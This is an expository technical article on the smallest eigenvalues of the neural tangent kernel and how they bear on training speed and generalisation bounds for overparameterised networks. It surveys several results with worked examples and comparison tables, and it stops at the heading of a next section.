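# Small eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel and generalisation bounds for overparameterised networks

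## The network, its Jacobian and the tangent kernel

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs agree with known answers, called labels, on a set of training examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. Generalisation theory concerns how well these networks, and other fitted models, predict on examples outside the training set.

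The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network assigns to every pair of inputs the inner product of the gradients of the network's output, with respect to all the weights, at those two inputs. This number is large when a small change to the weights that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that, as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, it stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. A very wide network therefore trains like a linear model with fixed features. For a linear model, one can calculate how fast it fits its data and how far its weights move. Both depend on the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the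 eigenvalue is the factor. Label patterns along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues take longer to fit and require the weights to move further.

### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes, using first the true labels and then random ones. A small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, or 33 per training image, reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels without explicit regularisers, which discourage overfitting. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units also fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000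 classes, a larger Inception model fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

A network does not have to be large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. For CIFAR10, that is a little over 100,000 weights. The weight count cannot explain the test accuracy, because it was the same in the run that generalised and the run that did not.

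These definitions follow Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, the main reference for what follows. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The training error of a function f is its average loss on the n training examples. Its test error is its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution, which held-out data can estimate. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A generalisation bound is an inequality that caps the test error, with high probability over the draw of the training set, using only quantities that can be computed without test data. A network that interpolates fits every training label exactly, so its training error is zero and a cap on the gap is also a cap on the test error. A bound is vacuous when the cap is no smaller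 than the largest value the error can take. For the share of wrong answers that value is 1, although on a two-class problem even a cap of 0.6 guarantees less than random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

The standard route to such a bound goes through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions F can match random signs:

R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

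where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E averages over the signs. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and c and changes by at most ρ when the prediction changes by 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − p over the training set, every f in F satisfies

test error − training error ≤ 2ρ R(F) + 3c √( ln(2/p) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples, c = 1 and p = 0.05, the last term is about 0.04, so the bound depends almost entirely on R(F). The random labels show that if F contains every function the architecture can express, some member of F matches almost any pattern of signs, so R(F) is close to 1. For a loss with ρ = 1 that never exceeds 1, the right-hand side is then greater than 2.

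One reply is that training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express, and that this smaller class has low complexity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the experiment rules out the simple form of this reply. If the reachable class were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. Random labels make the test error high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. A useful complexity measure has to depend on the labels, because one that ignores them takes the same value for true and random labels and fails for the same reason.

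Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older frameworks already account for this behaviour, and reproduces the CIFAR10 result with a Gaussian process, a kernel model with no neural network in it. The bounds from those frameworks depend on the compressed length of the fitted model, not on the size of the class it came from. Wilson cites one such bound, by Lotfi and colleagues, which shows with 95% confidence that a model with millions of weights has a CIFAR10 classification error of at most 16.6%. This bound is far from vacuous, but computing it requires training and compressing the network first, and Arora and colleagues wanted a number computable from the training data alone.

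Wilson's observation about other models also supports the kernel approach. Zhang and colleagues fitted the whole training set of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by solving one linear system in the inner products of the raw images, and got 1.2% test error with no regularisation. A linear model can therefore fit all its training data and still generalise, so a linear approximation to a network may keep the behaviour that needs explaining.

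Good generalisation may not require gradient descent. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, sample uniformly from the bounded weight settings of a ReLU network that interpolate the data. They prove that when some smaller network could also explain the data, the error falls, up to logarithmic factors, like the product of the two networks' sizes (width times depth) divided by n. Their explanation is that the small network's function corresponds to an exponentially larger share of the big network's weight settings than the badly generalising functions do. The guarantee requires such a small network to exist. The kernel analysis does not need one and applies to any labels, though its bound may be useless for some of them.

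### A two-layer network and its kernel matrix

Arora and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0), with r running from 1 to m.

The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neuron r counts as active on an input x when wᵣ·x ≥ 0. Each of the n training inputs has d coordinates and length 1, and each label lies between −1 and 1. The coordinates of the first-layer weight vectors wᵣ start as normal random numbers with mean 0 and a small standard deviation κ. The second-layer weights aᵣ are random signs that stay fixed during training. Training uses gradient descent with learning rate η on the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², with all n examples at every step.

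In the experiments, m and n were both 10,000. For the CIFAR images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, this gives about 31 million trainable weights and 10,000 labels. Freezing the second layer simplifies the algebra but does not make the problem linear, because changing wᵣ also changes which inputs activate neuron r.

The gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to wᵣ is aᵣxᵢ/√m if neuron r is active on xᵢ, and zero otherwise. Put the m pieces for input i side by side and they form a row of md numbers. Stack the n rows and the result is the Jacobian J, an n by md matrix. (Arora and colleagues work with its transpose, under the name Z.) The kernel matrix is K = JJᵀ, an n by n matrix with entries

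Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the share of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

The signs aᵣ drop out because each appears squared. The eigenvalues of K are the squared singular values of J. The smallest, λ_min, is positive exactly when the n rows of J are linearly independent. Any small shift in the n predictions can then be produced, to first order, by some change in the weights.

At the start of training K is random, but for large m the randomness averages out. Consider the plane through two inputs at angle θ. A random weight vector, projected onto that plane, points in a uniformly random direction. The directions that make the neuron active on one input fill half the circle, and the half-circles of the two inputs overlap in an arc of π − θ. The share of neurons active on both inputs therefore tends to (π − θ)/2π. Multiplying by the inner product gives the infinite-width kernel matrix H∞:

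H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

Every diagonal entry of H∞ is ½. The entry for two inputs at 60 degrees is 1/6, and the entry for two perpendicular inputs is 0. H∞ does not depend on the scale κ, because only the sign of wᵣ·x matters. It does not depend on the width m either, so it can be computed from the training inputs alone. At finite width, the entries of K at initialisation differ from those of H∞ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m.

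In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved that λ_min(H∞) is above zero if no two inputs are parallel, a condition that most real datasets meet. But inputs that are close together push the eigenvalue down, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that it may therefore approach zero as a dataset grows.

### Gradient descent as a linear recursion

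Write w for all the trainable weights in one long vector, u for the vector of the network's n predictions on the training inputs, and y for the labels. Replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights w₀:

u(w) ≈ u(w₀) + J(w − w₀),

with J fixed at its starting value. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, apply this expansion to deep networks as well. The linearised model is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the input.

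The gradient of the squared loss with respect to w is Jᵀ(u − y), so one step of gradient descent is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η Jᵀ(uₖ − y).

Multiply both sides by J and use K = JJᵀ, then subtract y:

uₖ₊₁ − y = (I − ηK)(uₖ − y).

This recursion replaces a problem in millions of weights with one in n numbers, the errors on the training examples. Each step multiplies the vector of errors by the same matrix, I − ηK. When κ is small, the predictions start near zero, so the errors start near −y and after k steps are approximately −(I − ηK)ᵏy.

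Eigenvectors untangle the recursion. Let v₁, …, vₙ be perpendicular eigenvectors of K, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Then

‖y − uₖ‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)².

Each term is the squared projection of the labels on one eigenvector. With a learning rate below 1/λ_max, terms with larger eigenvalues decay faster. Jacot and colleagues had already cited this as a reason to stop training early.

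The earlier convergence guarantee of Du and colleagues uses only the slowest rate. In continuous time, and with enough neurons, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ_min t), whatever the labels are. This bound is the same for true and random labels, although in practice networks fit random labels more slowly. The formula above depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues proved that it holds for the actual ReLU network, up to a small error, when m is large enough and κ small enough. They tested it with the worst possible labels, equal to the eigenvector of H∞ with the smallest eigenvalue, and training was very slow on both MNIST and CIFAR.

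The recursion is exact for the linearised model. In the real network, J changes whenever a neuron switches on or off for some training input, so the approximation is good only if few neurons switch during training, which must be proved separately.

The same algebra gives the distance the weights travel. Starting from predictions of zero, step k moves the weights by ηJᵀ(I − ηK)ᵏy. If λ_min is above zero and η is small enough, adding up all the steps gives a total movement of JᵀK⁻¹y, whose squared length is

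yᵀK⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² / λᵢ.

In the linearised model with kernel H∞ and zero initial outputs, the smallest change of weights that fits the labels has squared norm yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. This quadratic form matters more than λ_min alone because √(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) is the main term in Arora and colleagues' bound on the test error. They call this term a complexity measure of the data.

A shorter distance under one kernel does not guarantee a lower test error than a longer distance under another. In an early MNIST experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels had a length of about 220 on raw pixels. After a wavelet transform of the images, the length rose to 390, yet the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%. The two lengths come from different features, and hence different kernels. Comparing two sets of labels under the same kernel is more reliable.

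### Two inputs at a small angle

Two training inputs are enough to show how eigenvalues and labels combine. Suppose they are 0.1 radian apart. Their inner product is cos 0.1 ≈ 0.995, so the off-diagonal entries of H∞ are 0.995 × (π − 0.1)/2π ≈ 0.4817, and the diagonal entries are 0.5. The eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, along which both predictions rise together, has eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.4817 ≈ 0.982. The eigenvector (1, −1)/√2, along which the predictions move in opposite directions, has eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.4817 ≈ 0.018.

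| Labels y | Contribution of the eigenvalue 0.982 | Contribution of the eigenvalue 0.018 | yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.04 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.43 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 109 | 109 | 10.4 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.84 | 0.27 | 2.11 | 1.45 |

All three rows have the same inputs, and so the same kernel matrix and the same λ_min, but the quadratic form varies by a factor of more than 50. A small eigenvalue adds to the quadratic form only to the extent that the labels have a component along its eigenvector. Labels (1, 0.9) have only a slight component along it, so the total barely changes. In general, if the two labels differ by D, the small eigenvalue contributes about 27 D².

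The value 109 arises from the gradients at the two inputs being nearly the same vector. They are close because the inputs nearly coincide and only about 3% of the neurons are active on one input and inactive on the other. The difference between the gradients has length 0.19. For the predictions to differ by 2, the weights have to move at least 2/0.19 ≈ 10.4 in the direction of that difference, which is the distance in the table.

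Training time follows the same pattern. With a learning rate of 1, the error falls below 1% of its starting value in two steps for labels (1, 1) and in 249 steps for labels (1, −1).

When the inputs are moved closer, to 0.01 radian apart, the small eigenvalue drops to about 0.0016, eleven times smaller than before. The quadratic form rises to about 1,240 for labels (1, −1) but falls slightly, from 2.04 to 2.00, for (1, 1). The second dataset is therefore no worse than the first if near-duplicate inputs carry the same label, although it looks much worse judged by λ_min alone.

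Random labels break this condition. If the two inputs are 0.1 radian apart and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip, their labels disagree half the time, and the average of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is about 56. By contrast, two nearly identical photographs usually have the same true label.

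## Proving that the smallest eigenvalue is not too small

An analysis that allows arbitrary labels must cover labels that lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. Most proofs about wide networks therefore start with a lower bound on λ_min for the randomly initialised network. The gradient of the loss Φ = ½‖u − y‖² has squared length (u − y)ᵀK(u − y), which is at least 2λ_minΦ. As long as λ_min stays above zero, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero.

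A lower bound on λ_min does not by itself give a useful upper bound on test error. If every label lies between −1 and 1, yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at most n/λ_min, so the complexity measure of Arora and colleagues is at most √(2/λ_min). But λ_min(H∞) cannot exceed the diagonal entries, which are all ½, so this upper bound is at least 2. The lower bound on λ_min matters for training speed and for the width the proofs require, which usually grows as a power of 1/λ_min.

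The results differ in the network's depth, width and activation function (the function each neuron applies to its weighted input, such as the ReLU), and above all in what they assume about the training inputs. If two inputs are identical, K has two identical rows, so λ_min is zero however wide the network is.

### Inputs that are not parallel

Du and colleagues' result, that H∞ is positive definite when no two inputs are parallel, has a short geometric explanation. Let z be a vector of n numbers, one per training example, with length 1. Then

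zᵀH∞z = E ‖ Σᵢ zᵢ xᵢ 1[w·xᵢ ≥ 0] ‖²,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E averages over random weight vectors w. The smallest value of this expression over all z is λ_min(H∞).

Suppose the expression is zero for some z. Then the sum inside is zero for almost every w. Some w is perpendicular to x₁ but to no other input, because no other input is parallel to x₁. Moving w slightly across this position switches only the indicator for x₁, so the sum changes by z₁x₁. The sum is zero on both sides, so z₁ = 0. The same argument shows that every other entry of z is zero, which contradicts z having length 1.

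Opposite inputs count as parallel here because the indicators for x and −x switch at the same w, which breaks the argument. If x has weight z and −x has weight −z, the pair contributes zx to the sum whatever w is. With more than d such pairs in d dimensions, some choice of weights, not all zero, makes the contributions cancel, so λ_min(H∞) is zero.

### The closest pair sets a ceiling

Non-parallel inputs guarantee a positive eigenvalue of unknown size. A limit from above is easy to find. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, put weight 1/√2 on one example and −1/√2 on another, which gives

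λ_min(K) ≤ ½ ‖∇f(xᵢ) − ∇f(xₖ)‖².

For H∞ and two inputs at a small angle θ, the right-hand side is about θ/(2π). This is the small eigenvalue of the two-input example, which is 0.018 at 0.1 radian. Adding training examples can lower λ_min but can't raise it, so the closest pair in a dataset of any size gives an upper bound on λ_min.

The upper bound on λ_min would be much lower without the ReLU. Liu and Hui (2023), in *ReLU soothes the NTK condition number and accelerates optimization*, prove that if the gradients at two inputs form a small angle φ, then λ_min is at most a constant times φ². In an infinitely wide linear network, φ equals the input angle θ at every depth, so the bound shrinks like θ². In a ReLU network, some neurons are active for only one of the two inputs, which increases the angle between the gradients. With L hidden layers and all weights trained, their formula gives φ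 ≈ √(Lθ/π) when θ is small, so the bound shrinks only like θ. Two inputs 0.1 radian apart have gradients about 0.20 radian apart with one hidden layer and 0.36 with four.

Liu and Hui conclude that ReLU networks have a smaller condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest) than linear ones, and that depth reduces it further. They prove the comparison with linear networks for one hidden layer and any dataset. For deeper networks, they prove their claims for datasets of two inputs and support the rest with experiments.

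A large λ_min is not evidence of good generalisation, as very deep networks show. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* proves that, for unit-length inputs and a scaling that keeps the diagonal of the kernel matrix at 1, the entry for any two distinct inputs tends to ¼ as the depth L grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/L. In this limit the smallest eigenvalue is ¾, whatever the data. But a new input also has kernel value ¼ with every training input, so the kernel predicts the same number for every new input.

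### A bound from powers of inner products

The lower bound is harder to prove. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) proves one for ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes that the inputs have length about √d and are drawn independently from a distribution with Lipschitz concentration, which means that any function that changes slowly with its input takes nearly the same value on almost every draw. Gaussian inputs, uniform inputs on a sphere or a hypercube, and images from a generative adversarial network all have this property. The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimension, two such inputs are nearly perpendicular after subtracting the mean.

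The infinite-width kernel of a deep network is a sum over layers. Each term is the entrywise product of a matrix G, which contains the inner products of the features at one layer, with several matrices that record how often neurons in later layers are active on both inputs in a pair. By an inequality due to Schur, if P and Q are matrices without negative eigenvalues, the smallest eigenvalue of their entrywise product is at least λ_min(P) times the smallest diagonal entry of Q. The activity matrices have 1s on their diagonals, so λ_min of the whole kernel is at least the sum of the λ_min of the G matrices.

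A Hermite expansion handles the ReLU inside each G. Hermite polynomials are perpendicular to one another under the normal distribution, and writing the ReLU in terms of them gives, for inputs of length 1,

E[ max(w·xᵢ, 0) max(w·xⱼ, 0) ] = Σᵣ μᵣ² (xᵢ·xⱼ)ʳ,

with r running over 0, 1, 2 and so on, and μᵣ the r-th Hermite coefficient of the ReLU. For each r, the matrix of r-th powers has no negative eigenvalues, so a lower bound for one power is a lower bound for the sum. The matrix of r-th powers is itself a matrix of inner products, between longer vectors that list every product of r coordinates of an input. Stacking those vectors gives the r-th Khatri-Rao power of the data matrix. The vectors have dʳ entries instead of d, so 10,000 of them can be linearly independent even when d is 100.

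The last step uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which every eigenvalue of a matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For r-th powers the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are tiny.

The same idea works on H∞, where the series is explicit. With ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ,

H∞ᵢⱼ = ρ/4 + (1/2π)(ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …).

For 10,000 random inputs, uniform on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions (the pixel count of an MNIST image, though real digits are far from uniform), the average ρ² is 1/784. The off-diagonal squares in a row therefore add up to about 12.8, and Gershgorin's theorem gives no positive lower bound for the matrix of squares. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.05, so the matrix of fourth powers has λ_min of at least 0.95, and λ_min(H∞) is at least 0.95/(12π), or about 0.025. Keeping every power from the fourth up raises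 the bound to about 0.09. The largest possible value of λ_min(H∞) is 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that λ_min of the infinite-width kernel lies between μᵣ²d and Ld, up to constants, for any fixed even r ≥ 2. It is of order d only because the inputs have length √d, and would be of constant order for unit inputs. The result holds with high probability as long as n grows no faster than some power of d. A higher power requires a larger r, which makes the coefficient μᵣ² smaller. It is 0.080 at r = 2, 0.0066 at r = 4 and 0.0009 at r = 8. In their simulations of three-layer networks, λ_min grew linearly with d, as the theorem predicts. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) gives a bound for a variant of the kernel with the same failure probability, which also depends on the input dimension and not on the depth.

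### From infinite width to a real network

A real network has the random matrix K rather than its limit. The obvious way to transfer the bound is to compare the two matrices entry by entry. No eigenvalue can move by more than n times the largest entry error, so this approach needs every entry to be accurate to about λ_min/(2n). For the two-layer network of Arora and colleagues, the entry errors shrink like 1/√m, where m is the width, so m must be about 4n²/λ_min². With n = 10,000 and λ_min = 0.09, that is about 50 billion neurons. For deep networks, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the same approach needs about n⁴ neurons in every hidden layer, or perhaps n² with the best known convergence rates.

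Entrywise comparison is wasteful because it allows all the errors to conspire. K is an average of m independent random matrices, one per neuron, none with a negative eigenvalue, and averages of this kind rarely lose much of their smallest eigenvalue. Karhadkar and colleagues use a concentration inequality for such averages and need a width of only

m ≥ C (‖X‖²/λ) log(n/ε),

where ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products of the inputs, ε is the failure probability, λ is an infinite-width eigenvalue and C is an unspecified constant. For the same 10,000 random inputs ‖X‖² is about 21. With λ = 0.09 and ε = 0.05 the formula comes to about 2,800 times C.

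Nguyen and colleagues go further for deep networks and show that one wide layer is enough. At finite width,

K = Σₖ (FₖFₖᵀ) ∘ (Bₖ₊₁Bₖ₊₁ᵀ),

where ∘ is the entrywise product, Fₖ holds the features of the n inputs at layer k, and Bₖ₊₁ holds the signals that travel back from the output to the next layer. Schur's inequality again allows them to keep the term for a single layer and discard the rest. The matrix FₖFₖᵀ can have n non-zero eigenvalues only if layer k has at least n neurons, and n log² n neurons suffice, for a fixed failure probability. The wide layer can sit anywhere. Layers after it can be very narrow, and so can layers before it, provided none is exponentially narrower than the others.

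The hard part is showing that the inputs are still well spread out when they reach the wide layer. This requires bounding how much the earlier random layers can stretch distances, which the proof does by counting the activation patterns the network can produce. The version published in 2021 had a mistake in one lemma of this part, which affected a second lemma. A 2022 revision corrects both and leaves the main theorems unchanged.

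### Fewer neurons than examples

K = JJᵀ cannot have more non-zero eigenvalues than the network has weights, so any positive λ_min requires at least n weights. Two adjacent layers of √n neurons have n weights between them, so a network can meet this requirement with fewer than n neurons. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, prove that about n weights are enough, for smooth activation functions, inputs with Lipschitz concentration, and layers that widen by at most a constant factor from one to the next.

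Bombari and colleagues work with the block of the Jacobian for the weights between the last two hidden layers. They can't use feature matrices, because a layer with fewer than n neurons gives a matrix of rank less than n. Each row of the block contains every product of one feature and one backward signal, so its length is the product of the two widths. With the weights held fixed, rows for different inputs are independent. The proof then subtracts averages in three stages, which makes it possible to apply a known bound on the smallest singular value of a matrix with independent rows.

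The theorem requires the product of the last two hidden widths to grow faster than n log⁸ n. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR10, log⁸ n is about 190 million, so the condition, taken literally, would require about three million neurons in each of these layers. This requirement seems to be an artefact of the proof, because in simulations of three-layer networks with equal widths, λ_min grew in proportion to the product of the widths, with no sign of such a large threshold.

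*Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every layer has about n neurons and that the activation is smooth, but it does not require the inputs to come from any particular distribution. Its lower bound is c₀λ₁, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of expected inner products of the first-layer features. The bound still depends on the data through λ₁, which is usually shown to be positive by assuming that the inputs are separated. The constant c₀ also shrinks exponentially with depth.

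Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) sharpen this result in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They study training with added random noise, and their method has to average over rare bad initialisations, so a failure probability that falls like 1/m is too large. Theirs falls exponentially in m, and they also cover other ways of scaling the weights.

### Inputs in few dimensions

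Arguments that rely on nearly perpendicular inputs fail when d is fixed. On a sphere in three dimensions, 10,000 points are crowded, and no moderate power of the inner products gives a matrix with a dominant diagonal. A very high power gives one, but its coefficient in the series is so close to zero that the resulting bound is tiny. Karhadkar and colleagues replace the assumption about the distribution with a condition on the points themselves. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in d ≥ 3 dimensions, and δ is the smallest distance between any two of them, treating an input and its negative as the same point.

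For one hidden layer, they first reduce the problem to the matrix whose entries are the probabilities that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Schur's inequality removes the other factor, xᵢ·xⱼ, because its diagonal entries are 1. For a vector z of length 1 they then define a function on the sphere,

(Tz)(u) = Σᵢ zᵢ 1[u·xᵢ > 0],

which adds up the weights zᵢ of all the inputs in the hemisphere centred on u. This is a hemisphere transform. The average of (Tz)² over the sphere equals z multiplied by the matrix on both sides, so the smallest eigenvalue is the smallest average any z can achieve. A small eigenvalue means that positive and negative weights cancel in almost every hemisphere.

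To show that they cannot cancel too well, the proof breaks Tz into spherical harmonics, which play the role on a sphere that sines and cosines play on a circle. The transform multiplies each harmonic g by a known number κ. The average of (Tz)² is therefore at least

(smallest κ²) × ‖Dz‖²,

where D is the matrix of values of the chosen harmonics at the training inputs. The remaining task is to choose the harmonics. Those of high degree oscillate quickly and can tell nearby inputs apart, which keeps ‖Dz‖ large. But a hemisphere averages fast oscillations almost to nothing, so their κ is small. The closer the inputs, the higher the degree the proof needs, and the smaller the bound.

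An input and its negative have to count as the same point because only harmonics of one parity contribute. An odd harmonic takes opposite values at x and −x, so the corresponding columns of D differ only in sign.

The lower bound is of order δ², divided by a factor of at most about d³ up to logarithms. Ignoring that factor, λ_min lies between order δ² and order δ′, where δ′ is the smallest distance between inputs when their negatives are not considered. The upper bound comes from the closest pair. For two inputs, λ_min is proportional to the distance between them, so the upper bound has the right order and the lower bound is loose. For networks with more layers, the lower bound weakens to δ⁴, because the proof uses only the features of the first hidden layer, and the ReLU separates nearby inputs less well than its derivative does. The corresponding upper bound for deep networks does not use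 separation.

Uniform random inputs turn these bounds into numbers. Among n inputs there are about n²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair lies within distance δ is proportional to δ^(d−1). The closest pair is therefore about n^(−2/(d−1)) apart, and λ_min lies between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms and constants. For n = 10,000:

| Input dimension d | Lower scale, n^(−4/(d−1)) | Upper scale, n^(−2/(d−1)) |
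|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Omitting the logarithmic factors makes the lower bound look much larger than it is when d is small. With a failure probability of 5%, the full bound at d = 10 is about 0.00003 times a constant, which is about 500 times smaller than the table entry. At d = 3 it is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ times a constant.

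The upper scale equals exp(−2 ln n/(d−1)). It stays away from zero as n grows only if d grows at least in proportion to ln n, and by the lower bound this growth is also enough. The requirement is mild, since going from 10,000 examples to a million while keeping both scales near their original values means raising d only from 10 to about 15. If d stays at 10, the lower and upper scales fall to 0.002 and 0.05. For real data, however, a high nominal dimension does not guarantee a positive δ, because one duplicated image makes δ zero however many pixels it has.

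In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) need a bound of this kind for inputs that are not on a sphere. Their network has one hidden layer with biases (constants added to each neuron's input), and the inputs have a bounded density in p dimensions. They find that 1/λ_min is at most about n^(8/p), again up to logarithms, which is the square of the bound for uniform inputs on a sphere of the same intrinsic dimension. With n = 10,000 and p = 9, the guaranteed λ_min is 0.0003, compared with 0.017 in the table.

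With a weaker lower bound on λ_min, they need a much wider network. One of their conditions requires the width to be at least a multiple of (n/λ_min)²⁴, so halving λ_min multiplies that requirement by about 17 million. The rate at which their test error falls with n depends on p and the smoothness of the target function, but not on λ_min, because they stop training before the directions with the smallest eigenvalues matter.

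### Why the whole spectrum does not settle it

The limiting distribution of a random matrix's eigenvalues does not determine λ_min, because a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues can lie below its lower edge without changing the limit. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, compute such a limit for a two-layer network with about as many weights as examples. They can ignore the part of the kernel matrix that comes from the output weights, because its rank is of order √n, too small to affect the limit.

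The limiting distribution cannot bound λ_min from below, because each eigenvalue carries a weight of 1/n. With 10,000 examples, 100 zero eigenvalues would carry only 1% of the total weight, and their share tends to zero as n grows. A network could therefore have a limiting distribution that starts at 0.2 and a λ_min of zero. Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection to using Fan and Wang's earlier description of the full spectrum. If the limiting distribution puts positive weight near zero, however, some eigenvalues must be close to zero.

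### Comparing the bounds

Tsipory and colleagues survey the earlier lower bounds, including one by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) for a network with fixed output weights and one by Montanari and Zhong that needs only about n weights in total. Song and colleagues get a constant lower bound for bounded activations with about n^(5/3)/d neurons. The table compares the main results, omitting constants and logarithms. In it, m is the width and λ₁ is the first-layer eigenvalue in the bound of Banerjee and colleagues.

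| Result | Hidden layers | Activation | Inputs | Width | Lower bound on λ_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1 | ReLU | no two parallel | infinite | positive, size unknown |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | 1 | ReLU or smooth | separated | n | m |
| Montanari and Zhong | 1 | general | uniform on a sphere, n at most a power of d | n/d | constant |
| Nguyen and colleagues | any number | ReLU | Lipschitz concentration, length √d | n in one layer | d, in the infinite-width scaling |
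| Bombari and colleagues | several | smooth | Lipschitz concentration, length √d | last two widths multiply to n | product of the last two widths |
| Banerjee and colleagues | any number | smooth | λ₁ above zero | n in every layer | λ₁ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | 1 | ReLU | separation δ on the unit sphere | ‖X‖²d³/δ² | δ²/d³ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | 2 or more | ReLU | separation δ on the unit sphere | nd³/δ⁴ in the first layer, never increasing | δ⁴/d³ |
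| Tsipory and colleagues | any number | smooth, bounded | λ₁ above zero | n/λ₁ | mλ₁, without output scaling |
| El Khoury and colleagues | 1, with biases | ReLU | bounded density in p dimensions | infinite | n^(−8/p) |

Most of the difference between the entries m, d and "constant" in the last column comes from scaling conventions rather than the strength of the bounds. Removing the factor 1/√m from the two-layer network multiplies every gradient by √m and every eigenvalue of K by m. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate m times smaller, and the number of steps stays the same. Doubling the length of the inputs multiplies the kernel of a ReLU network without biases by four. Averaging the loss over the n examples instead of summing it does not change K but divides the rate of convergence by n.

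To compare the bounds fairly, we can divide λ_min by a typical diagonal entry of the same matrix. The bound of Nguyen and colleagues then becomes a constant, since the bound and the diagonal entries are both of order d at fixed depth. For Bombari and colleagues, the diagonal entries are of order d times the width of the last hidden layer, so the ratio scales as the width of the second-to-last hidden layer divided by d. This ratio is constant when that width is comparable to d and shrinks as the layer gets narrower.

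Lower bounds on λ_min are directly comparable only if they concern the same matrix and use the same scaling. H∞ comes from training only the first layer. Training the output weights too adds a positive semidefinite matrix, which can raise λ_min but never lower it. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives an explicit lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a related matrix, the covariance of a wide random network's outputs on the training inputs, assuming that this matrix is positive definite. This covariance is one term in the infinite-width tangent kernel of a deep network, so once the scalings agree, the bound also holds for the kernel, but a bound for the kernel does not imply one for the covariance.

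Nearly all of these results concern random weights. *PC Layer* (2026), a method for pre-training language models, instead assumes bounds on the singular values of the weight matrices, which training can enforce directly. An upper bound on the singular values is enough to bound the kernel's largest eigenvalue from above, but the lower bound on λ_min also assumes that the layer widths form a pyramid.

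## Showing that training stays close to its starting point

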